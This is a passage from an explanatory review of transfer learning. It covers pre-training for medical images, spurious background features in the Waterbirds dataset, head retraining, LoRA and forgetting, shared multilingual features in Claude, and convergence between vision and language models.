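The 2019 conclusion still fits large collections of chest X-rays, but it has not held up as a general rule. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared starting weights on 816,183 X-rays from seven datasets. These included weights from ordinary ImageNet training and from DINOv3, which Meta trained on 1.7 billion images by self-supervision, without labels. With the better of two architectures and high-resolution images, DINOv3 beat ImageNet by 0.1 to 0.9 points of AUC on the six adult datasets, but it had no significant advantage on the children's X-rays. These comparisons show that the choice of pre-trained weights matters little, but they don't test pre-training against training from scratch.

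Pre-training helps a great deal on smaller retinal datasets. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) reports that pre-trained networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch on all four tasks. The improvement ranged from 5.18 per cent for cross-sectional scans of the retina to 18.41 per cent for grading diabetic retinopathy in colour photographs, which look more like ImageNet pictures than the scans do.

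Frozen networks give cleaner evidence about features because the copied layers don't train, so well-scaled initial weights can't make them train faster. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained only small additions on top of a frozen DINOv3. On one set of chest X-rays, a linear head reached an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.777 for BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. On CT scans, DINOv3 scored 0.798 and a specialised model scored 0.731, although the latter had trained on only about 50,000 scans.

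The same features did much worse on images that look less like photographs. DINOv3 was no better at detecting tumours on microscope slides than an old ImageNet network, which scored 0.842. A model trained on such slides scored 0.965. DINOv3's error rates for tracing neurons in electron microscope images were about ten times those of classic methods. It also did very poorly at outlining tumours in PET scans, which show the body's chemical activity as well as its structure.

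Training on medical images doesn't guarantee better features either. RETFound was pre-trained on 904,170 retinal photographs and 736,442 cross-sectional scans. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model for Detecting Ocular and Systemic Diseases?* (2025) compared it with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The largest DINOv2 model was better at detecting eye diseases, while RETFound was better at predicting diseases elsewhere in the body from subtle changes in the retina. ImageNet weights remain the usual starting point for small datasets such as dental X-rays, according to *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026).

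The matched-weights test has also produced a different result for networks that generate images. In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026), researchers fine-tuned such networks to produce brain scans, and ImageNet weights worked better than either matched random weights or pre-training on medical images. Starting directly from ImageNet weights gave a score of 40.17 on a measure of the distance between generated and real scans, where lower is better. Training on general radiology images between ImageNet and the brain scans worsened the score to 75.40. The researchers also reset blocks of the fine-tuned network to their earlier weights, and found that how far a block's weights had moved did not predict how much the network depended on the change.

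## Bird photographs: what fine-tuning keeps and what it damages

A fine-tuned network can fail on its new task because its layers have lost a feature the task needs, or because the layers still encode the feature but the head gives it too little weight. Retraining the head helps only in the second case. Much of the evidence for this distinction comes from a set of altered bird photographs.

### A shortcut in the background

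Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study classifiers that rely on the background. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new scenes, and the task is to tell water birds from land birds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the water birds are seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards. The water scenes show oceans and lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training images, 95 per cent of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, while in the test images each kind is split equally between the two backgrounds. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the size of each group.

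| Bird | Background | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Land | Water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Water | Land | 56 | 642 |
| Water | Water | 1,057 | 642 |

A classifier that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95 per cent, but would misclassify every water bird on land. Average accuracy hides such failures, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

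Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 until it classified every training image correctly. On test images with the groups in the same proportions as in the training set, its accuracy was 97.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0 per cent. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which trains the network on the error of whichever group is doing worst, raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9 per cent. It worked better when they also stopped the network from memorising the training images, because a network that has memorised all 56 water birds on land has no error left in that group to correct. Worst-group accuracy reached 84.6 per cent with a strong penalty on large weights and 86.0 per cent with early stopping.

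### Retraining only the head

Group DRO retrains the whole network, including its features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether the problem was only in the head. They fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, froze it, and replaced its head with a new linear one trained on images it had not seen, with equal numbers from all four groups. The smallest group in the validation set has 133 images, so they had only 532 images in each balanced set. They averaged the weights of ten heads trained on different balanced subsets, and used an L1 penalty so that each head would ignore irrelevant units.

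| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Same network with a retrained head | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% |

The average fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background is a helpful clue. The same method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent when the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men.

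The new head received the same activations as the old one, so the layers must already have encoded the kind of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. On these images, a network trained on the usual Waterbirds mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7 per cent. Another network, trained without any birds over the wrong background, scored 38.4 per cent on the ordinary test and 94 per cent on the grey one. A network trained only on birds against grey did only slightly better, at 95.5 per cent.

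A network can encode the bird well and still misclassify it. Suppose b is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and g is +1 for a water background, −1 for land and 0 for grey. A head that computes b + 1.5g gives a water bird on land a score of −0.5 and classifies it as a land bird. The same bird on grey scores 1, which is correct. A new head that computes b + 0.2g gives the bird on land a score of 0.8, which is also correct. The real network behaves roughly like this, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that its output for a picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone.

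Pre-training could be the reason the bird features were so good, since ImageNet contains many birds. To check, the researchers trained smaller networks from random weights. The top half of each training picture held an easy clue, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half held a harder one. When the easy clue matched the right answer in 95 or 99 per cent of training pictures, a new head could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. When it matched in 100 per cent, the original networks got every picture wrong in which the easy clue pointed to the wrong answer. A new head could still recover the harder feature when the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not reliably when it showed cars or trucks. So a network can learn a feature that it barely uses, but a sufficiently easy and reliable shortcut can stop it from learning that feature.

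Retraining the head also has limits on ImageNet itself. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classifies it by shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining its head on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4 per cent.

### Why the balance of the data matters

Some later researchers found that retraining the head helped even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the old, which suggested that training in two stages was itself beneficial. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) by varying the ratio of rare to common images separately for each stage, from 1:20 to 1:1. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the second set was better balanced than the first. Several earlier methods that worked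 had improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving extra weight to images the first network misclassified.

We would expect this from the calculation with b and g. If the background still predicts the answer in 95 per cent of the new data, relying on it helps the new head fit that data, just as it helped the old head fit the original data. Someone has to know, or guess, which feature is misleading.

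In at least one recent comparison, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), retraining the head still improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds more than retraining every layer did. Fine-tuning a whole ResNet-50 with group DRO raised that accuracy from 51.6 to 73.8 per cent. The baseline accuracy from ordinary fine-tuning was 60.0 per cent in the original study and 74.9 in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment. It depends heavily on the training settings, so only comparisons within one study are safe.

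### How fine-tuning distorts good features

The Waterbirds test images contain the same kinds of birds and scenes as the training images, only in different proportions. Fine-tuning can do more damage when a network later receives inputs unlike anything in the target data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained why with a two-layer linear network. (They are not the group that compared the two skull networks.)

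The network outputs v · Wx. The matrix W turns the input x into features, and the vector v is the head. For a training example with correct answer y, let e = v · Wx − y be the error, and let the loss be e². Its slopes are

- for the head: 2e Wx
- for the feature layer: 2e v xᵀ

After one training step with learning rate η, the features of any other input u become

W′u = Wu − 2ηe v (x · u).

The last factor is the inner product of the training input and u. If the two are perpendicular, it is zero and the features of u don't change. With many training examples, the features of u don't change if u is perpendicular to all of them. The update also changes the head, by −2ηe Wx. Fine-tuning therefore adjusts the head to suit the changed features of the target data, but the network applies the same head to the unchanged features of u.

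Suppose the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pre-training has produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so W = (1, 1). The head is a single number, v, which starts at zero. Every target example, such as x = (1, 0) with the answer 2, lies on the first axis.

Linear probing raises v to 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning raises both v and the first weight, w₁, and leaves w₂ at 1. The slope for v is proportional to w₁ and the slope for w₁ is proportional to v, so with very small steps v² − w₁² keeps its starting value of −1. Training ends when vw₁ = 2, which gives v ≈ 1.25 and w₁ ≈ 1.60.

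| Method | v | W | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Linear probing | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | 2 | 1.25 |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Fine-tuning fits the target data perfectly but gets the other axis wrong. Training the head first avoids this problem here because it reduces the error e to zero. Both slopes have e as a factor, so they are also zero and later fine-tuning changes nothing.

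The example depends on good pre-trained features. If W had started at (1, 1.6), linear probing would have given 3.2 for (0, 1), and fine-tuning would have given the correct answer, 2. Kumar and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to features that are close to ideal and to test inputs that include directions missing from the target data. Under those conditions, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on the unfamiliar inputs throughout training, so stopping early doesn't help. On inputs like the target data, fine-tuning does better whenever the pre-trained features are slightly wrong, because it can correct them.

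### Ten tests on real images

Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on real networks with ten pairs of training and test sets. In one pair, the training images of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. In another, the network was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

| Method | Average accuracy on images like the training data | Average accuracy on the ten different test sets |
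|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten test sets. The two exceptions were new test sets that other researchers had collected to resemble the training data as closely as possible. The largest gap was for models trained on sketches and tested on the other kinds of picture, where fine-tuning scored 55.5 per cent, linear probing 79.7 and the combined method 80.7. Training the head first adds little time, because a linear head trains much faster than a whole network.

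Early stopping did not remove the gap. Even when the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate that worked best on the unfamiliar images, fine-tuning averaged 61.3 per cent and linear probing 67.1. The gap also depended on the quality of the pre-training, as the theory predicts. With features from an older method, fine-tuning could do better than linear probing on unfamiliar images too.

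The evidence that distortion causes the gap is less decisive. In the test with bears and other animals, the researchers measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's activation vector. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The vectors for unfamiliar images moved less, as predicted, but still 89 per cent as far, whereas in the linear theory some don't move at all. Real photographs of polar bears and black bears have much in common, so few inputs are close to perpendicular to the training data. The result for head-first training is clearer, because both distances fell to about 0.001.

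### Low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning of a large language model produces a new copy of every weight for each task. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper alternative. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

If the layer has n inputs and m outputs, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The constant α controls the size of the addition, and the rank r is usually small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, A and B together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so training begins with the original network.

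When r = 1, A is a single row and B is a single column, so the method computes one number from the input, A · x, and adds B multiplied by that number to the output. A higher rank r allows r such pairs of input and output directions. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes the method's assumption that the changes a new task requires have a low rank.

The four ways to reuse a network differ in what they can do to its original abilities.

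| Choice | What training changes | Effect on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers | A new head | None, if the old head is kept |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Can cause forgetting |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | Every weight, starting with a good head | Can cause forgetting, but features may move much less |
| LoRA | A low-rank addition to each chosen matrix | Can cause forgetting while the addition is in place |

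Biderman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and forgets less. It could forget less partly because it learns less, and so changes the network less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared language models that had reached equal accuracy on six classification tasks. LoRA still forgot less, as measured by how well the model predicted missing words in a sample of its pre-training text. But at high learning rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

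To find the cause, they used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. Full fine-tuning changed the existing directions slightly, while LoRA often added strong new ones unlike any in the original matrix, which they called intruder dimensions. Across training runs with different learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions correlated with forgetting at 0.97 but did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task.

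They then weakened only the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a model fine-tuned on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30 per cent of their strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1 per cent. Weakening an original direction of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence that the intruders cause forgetting, and that the model did not need them at full strength for the new task.

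### What the 2026 comparisons found

Comparisons from 2026 disagree about whether LoRA reduces forgetting, mostly because they hold different things constant. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several language tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But final average accuracy was 64.5 per cent with full fine-tuning and 59.5 with LoRA, so the LoRA model must have learned the tasks less well to begin with.

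When the two methods learn equally well, the advantage can disappear. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, new answers to questions from four datasets. On medical questions, full fine-tuning learned 191 answers and forgot 264, while LoRA learned 193 and forgot 286. The two methods also learned and forgot similar numbers of answers on the other three datasets.

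*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) offers the best explanation of the conflict. Its experiments reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result when they used only the learning rate that was best for the new task. At lower rates, however, full fine-tuning could also learn less and forget less. In experiments with GPT-2, some version of full fine-tuning always beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. These runs used the same optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes) for fine-tuning as for pre-training, which itself reduced forgetting.

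LoRA remains a good choice among parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six of them in 12 settings, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine. In one of the other three, with a Qwen model, it had the most forgetting because the chosen learning rate was unusually high. A fair comparison therefore needs to test several learning rates for each method and report learning and forgetting together.

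### Lost features and unread features

All these scores measure forgetting by the network's answers, so they can't show whether a feature has disappeared or later layers have stopped reading it properly. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by giving each feature two vectors. The length of the first, φᵢ, shows how strongly the layer encodes the feature. A later layer uses the second, the readout vector, to read the feature from the activations.

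Suppose a layer encodes "yellow" along (1, 0) and "round" along (0, 1), and a later layer reads yellow with the vector (1, 0). The table shows how learning a new task can change the network's response to a yellow object that is not round.

| Change during the new task | New vector for yellow | Old readout | Can a new readout recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | Not needed |
| Both features rotate by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | 0 | Yes, completely |
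| Yellow fades by half | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | Yes, by doubling the weight, but noise doubles too |
| Yellow vanishes | (0, 0) | 0 | No |

After the rotation the network has forgotten yellow, judging by its answers, but the feature is intact. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment. They describe the loss of the feature itself as a fall in its allocated capacity,

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²,

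where the sum includes the feature itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In the rock-paper-scissors triangle, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two-thirds. Capacity falls when vectors rotate towards one another, and also when a feature that already overlaps with others fades.

Features don't have to be perpendicular for a linear readout to be perfect, although Masip and colleagues state that they do. If yellow moves to (0.6, 0.8) while round stays at (0, 1), the readout (1.67, 0) still separates them exactly, but it amplifies any noise by two-thirds. Their claim is more accurate in superposition, where no set of linear readouts can separate all the features.

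In their simplest model, the average update to a feature's vector is proportional to the average of e × fᵢ, where e is the error on the new task and fᵢ is the feature's activation. A feature that is never active in the new task therefore doesn't change, for the same reason that u kept its features in Kumar and colleagues' network. The lack of change caused errors in that network because the head had adapted to other inputs, but here it protects the old task, which keeps its own head. The model predicts the most forgetting when old features are active in the new task but relate differently, or not at all, to its answers. Experiments with artificial data matched this prediction, and forgetting was worse in deeper networks. Weight decay can also make unused features fade.

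To study a real network, the researchers trained a vision transformer on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, one pair after another, with a separate head for each. They followed the five most important features of each task using a crosscoder, which learns one set of latents for several versions of a network. As accuracy on old tasks fell, the features overlapped about as much as before, but their vectors faded, meaning they became shorter. The researchers then built new heads from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped the others only slightly, so they concluded that fading was the main cause of the lost accuracy.

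That conclusion is tentative because the researchers built the heads from a formula, and trained heads might have recovered more. The method also has the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, such as latents that change with the random seed.

### Testing old features with a new head

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) used a simpler test that needs no list of features. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, they measured how far accuracy on an old task had fallen, first with the network's own head and then with a new linear head trained on the old task's data. They called the first loss shallow forgetting and the second deep forgetting. If the network's own accuracy falls from 90 to 50 per cent but a new head still reaches 88, shallow forgetting is 40 points and deep forgetting is about two.

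In tests on three image collections, including the one that supplied the birds for Waterbirds, pre-trained networks showed almost no deep forgetting. In networks trained from scratch, mixing a small sample of old images into the new training data prevented most of it. Preventing shallow forgetting took far more old images, and it disappeared only when nearly all of them remained available during training. A few stored images are enough to keep two classes apart in activation space, but many boundaries fit so few points, and the head may learn one that misclassifies the rest of the old images.

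The gap between shallow and deep forgetting was much smaller when each task had its own head. Masip and colleagues' transformer also had separate heads, which may partly explain why repairing the readout helped so little.

Shuttleworth and colleagues applied a similar test to LoRA. They fine-tuned a language model on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA addition into the weights before starting the next, and trained a new head for every task before measuring accuracy. Full fine-tuning preserved performance on earlier tasks better than LoRA did, and the lowest ranks lost the most. The new heads could correct any change in the readout, so most of this loss was probably in the features. Each task had added intruder dimensions to the merged weights. Keeping a separate LoRA addition for each task avoids this build-up because the original weights never change.

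## The opposite of small: features shared across languages and across models

Most of the transfers described so far needed at least a new head trained on the target task. A multilingual language model can often apply a skill in French that it learned mostly from English text, with no new training. This would be easy to explain if its middle layers used the same features for a sentence's meaning in every language, since later layers could then process those features the same way for any input language.

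Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for features shared across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, and the model completed it with the word for "large" or "big" in the language of the prompt.

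### Tracing the circuit

The researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million latents to replace the small two-layer networks inside Claude's transformer layers. They copied the attention patterns from the original model, kept them fixed, and added error terms for what the transcoder did not reproduce.

For a given prompt, the total input to a latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the words of the prompt and the error terms, so the researchers could calculate each contribution, much as the OpenAI group had done for curve detectors. They drew the latents as nodes and the contributions as arrows, removed those with little effect on the answer, and grouped latents with related meanings by hand. The three graphs had the same main parts.

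| Group of latents | Position in the model | Shared between languages? |
|---|---|---|
| Small size | Early layers, at the word "small" | Yes |
| Opposite | Middle layers, at the last token | Yes |
| Say "large" | After the "opposite" latents | Yes |
| Language of the text | First few layers, at the last token | No |
| Say "large" in a particular language | Close to the output | No |

Of the 27 latents in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 contributed enough to remain in all three graphs. The model therefore encoded much the same properties in each language, but the latents that mattered most to the answer varied.

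The graphs also leave out an important step. The "opposite" latents lead to "large" partly by changing which words the attention heads draw on, but the method can't show how because it takes the attention patterns as given.

### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

An attribution graph describes the model with the transcoder in place, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of latents in Claude itself and activated another instead.

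| Suppressed | Activated instead | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Synonym | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Small size | Heat | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | A different language | "Large", in the new language |

The "synonym" and "heat" latents came from English prompts but also had the expected effect in French and Chinese. This is much better evidence of shared features than the activations alone.

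However, the synonym latents needed six times their normal activation. The answer changed at about four times normal activation in each language. As with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, such strong steering tests what the latents can do more directly than how much they usually contribute.

The synonym and antonym latents had opposite effects, but the directions that activate them had a positive inner product in every synonym-antonym pair. The angle between two latents' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether the latents have similar effects.

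Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successful cases. The three prompts show that Claude can use shared features to find an opposite, but not how often it handles other tasks this way.

### More sharing in a larger model

To measure sharing more broadly, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and their translations, and recorded which latents were active anywhere in each version. They then divided the number active in both languages by the number active in either. If eight latents are active on an English paragraph and eight on its French translation, with six in common, the overlap is 6/10, or 0.6. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

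Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts (English and Chinese, French and Chinese). According to Anthropic's summary of the research, Haiku's shared proportion was more than twice the smaller model's. The exact ratio may depend partly on the transcoders, because feature splitting can hide some of the sharing.

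The shared "say large" latents often promoted English words more strongly than French or Chinese ones, whose prediction depended more on the language-specific latents near the output. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the default output.

### An English network with a new vocabulary

The circuit offers a mechanism for transfer between languages, but Claude had trained on all three, so it doesn't show whether features learned from English alone would work in French. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, had tested this with a much smaller model similar to BERT. They proceeded in four steps:

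1. They trained a transformer on English text to predict missing words.
2. They froze all its layers except the token embeddings and learned new embeddings from text in another language.
3. They put the English embeddings back, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the network on a task with English labels.
4. They replaced the English embeddings with the new ones and tested the network in the other language.

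The network never received a labelled example in the other language, and its body had learned only from English. One task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A second task was to search a paragraph for the answer to a question. The scores in the table are averages across languages, including English.

| Method | Sentence pairs, 15 languages (accuracy) | Questions, 11 languages (F1) |
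|---|---|---|
| New token embeddings only | 67.8% | 61.1% |
| Also new position embeddings, noise during fine-tuning and small extra layers | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| Joint training on English and the other language | 71.1% | 67.0% |

Guessing would score about 33 per cent on the sentence pairs. The basic method came within 3.3 points of joint training, so the English layers had learned much that was useful in other languages. But the new embeddings had been trained to suit those layers, so the experiment shows that the layers could process another language when given suitable inputs, not that they already encoded its words.

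Grammar transferred less well than meaning. Artetxe and colleagues moved networks from other languages to English. The transferred networks did about as well as an English network at judging whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, but much worse on grammar tests, such as judging whether a verb agreed with its subject.

The method also has a limit when the original network is already multilingual. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) reports that learning only new embeddings for such a network, XLM-R, always gave worse results than leaving it unchanged. XLM-R's embeddings for different languages, or at least for different scripts, occupy separate regions. New embeddings that all start from one random distribution don't reach the regions that the frozen layers were trained to use.

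### Shared grammar and separate scripts

More recent models do share some grammatical features across languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied Llama-3-8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They trained probes to detect properties such as gender, number and tense in each language, then identified the 32 sparse-autoencoder latents that most affected each probe.

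For the same property, the overlap between languages reached 50 per cent, which for two lists of 32 means about 21 latents in common. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every latent that was influential in at least two languages cut the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those latents cut it to 64 per cent, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

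These removals test what the probes use, which may differ from what Llama uses to produce text. The autoencoders were also trained mostly on English. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders could reconstruct other languages, but autoencoders trained this way may still miss some features that English lacks.

Other latents clearly belong to one language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found some in Gemma 2 2B by comparing translations of the same sentences. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found both shared and language-specific latents in Llama 3.2 1B. The latents shared by nine or more of the 15 languages studied were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and suppressing those shared by all 15 made text prediction worse by a similar amount in every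 language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that models encode the writing system more than linguistic structure. This would fit the separate regions in XLM-R and the lower overlap between scripts in Anthropic's smaller model.

### Comparing separately trained networks

A single network could share features between languages because it was trained on them together. A stronger claim is that networks trained separately, on different kinds of data, arrive at the same features. Curve detectors, which appear in many vision models, are one example. But comparing lists of latents is an unreliable general test, because even two autoencoders trained on the same network can produce different lists. Researchers therefore usually compare how two networks arrange the same inputs.

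*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different kinds of shadows of the same world.

Their main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of n inputs, they find the k nearest other inputs in each network and count how many appear in both lists. The score is

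s = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k,

where Nₐ(i) and N_b(i) are the two lists for input i. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use photographs and their captions, so each input is a pair.

In a small example, both networks place five inputs along a line, and k is 2. The networks differ only in where they place the horse.

| Input | Position in vision model | Two nearest | Position in language model | Two nearest | In both lists |
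|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | Dog, horse | 0 | Dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | Cat, horse | 1 | Cat, horse | 2 |
| Horse | 3 | Dog, cat | 6 | Car, bus | 0 |
| Car | 7 | Bus, horse | 7 | Horse, bus | 2 |
| Bus | 9 | Car, horse | 9 | Car, horse | 2 |

The score is 8/10, or 0.8. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here. The score does not depend on exact distances. For example, the horse is four units from the car in one network and one unit in the other, but it is among the car's two nearest neighbours in both.

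Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to vision models. The highest similarity score between the two kinds of model was only about 0.16, and they left open whether that was strong or weak similarity.

They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also proved convergence in an idealised world. There, a network learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. The inner product of its activation vectors for a and b approaches, up to a constant,

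log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

If a and b each occur in a tenth of cases and occur together in a twentieth, their pointwise mutual information is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. When every event has exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and text, so both networks learn the same inner products. Real data don't meet that condition, and Huh and colleagues themselves asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

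### Criticisms and replies

Large networks can look similar by chance. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of similarity between networks, compares all the pairwise similarities between inputs at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA scores for unrelated networks rise with the width of their layers. Depth also raises scores when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, because deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

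To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions and found a threshold c that few of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then replaced each score s with (s − c)/(1 − c), or with zero if that was negative. With c = 0.5, the score of 0.8 in the example would become 0.6. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the overall arrangement.

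Even this narrower claim depends on how many inputs are compared. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) observed that in a small collection, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both networks simply because there is only one other car. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. With k fixed at 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models for the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

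When k grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also tested newer language models and found that better scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer came with the increase in overlap that the 2024 trend predicted.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputed the idea that convergence is only local. The study linked all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible tree and compared the links across networks. Larger models tended to share more links, as well as more neighbours. When the lengths of the links also had to match closely, the scores fell by about 94 per cent and the trend with model size weakened.

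The tree is less independent of the neighbour test than it seems, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88 per cent of the links shared between the vision and language models they studied were of this kind. They also criticised the correction for CKA because it subtracts a threshold set mainly by the layers with the highest chance scores, which can rise faster with model size than the real score does. In one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

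*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) responded to the finding that the trend had stopped. Across 21 language models, including newer ones, the correlation between general knowledge and overlap with a vision model was 0.46 on the original Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with overlap.

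The best overlap between separately trained vision and language models was above 0.3, higher than for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. These tests address the objection about newer models, but they again used 1,024 inputs, so they don't address the one about fine detail in large collections.

### What a similar arrangement leaves open

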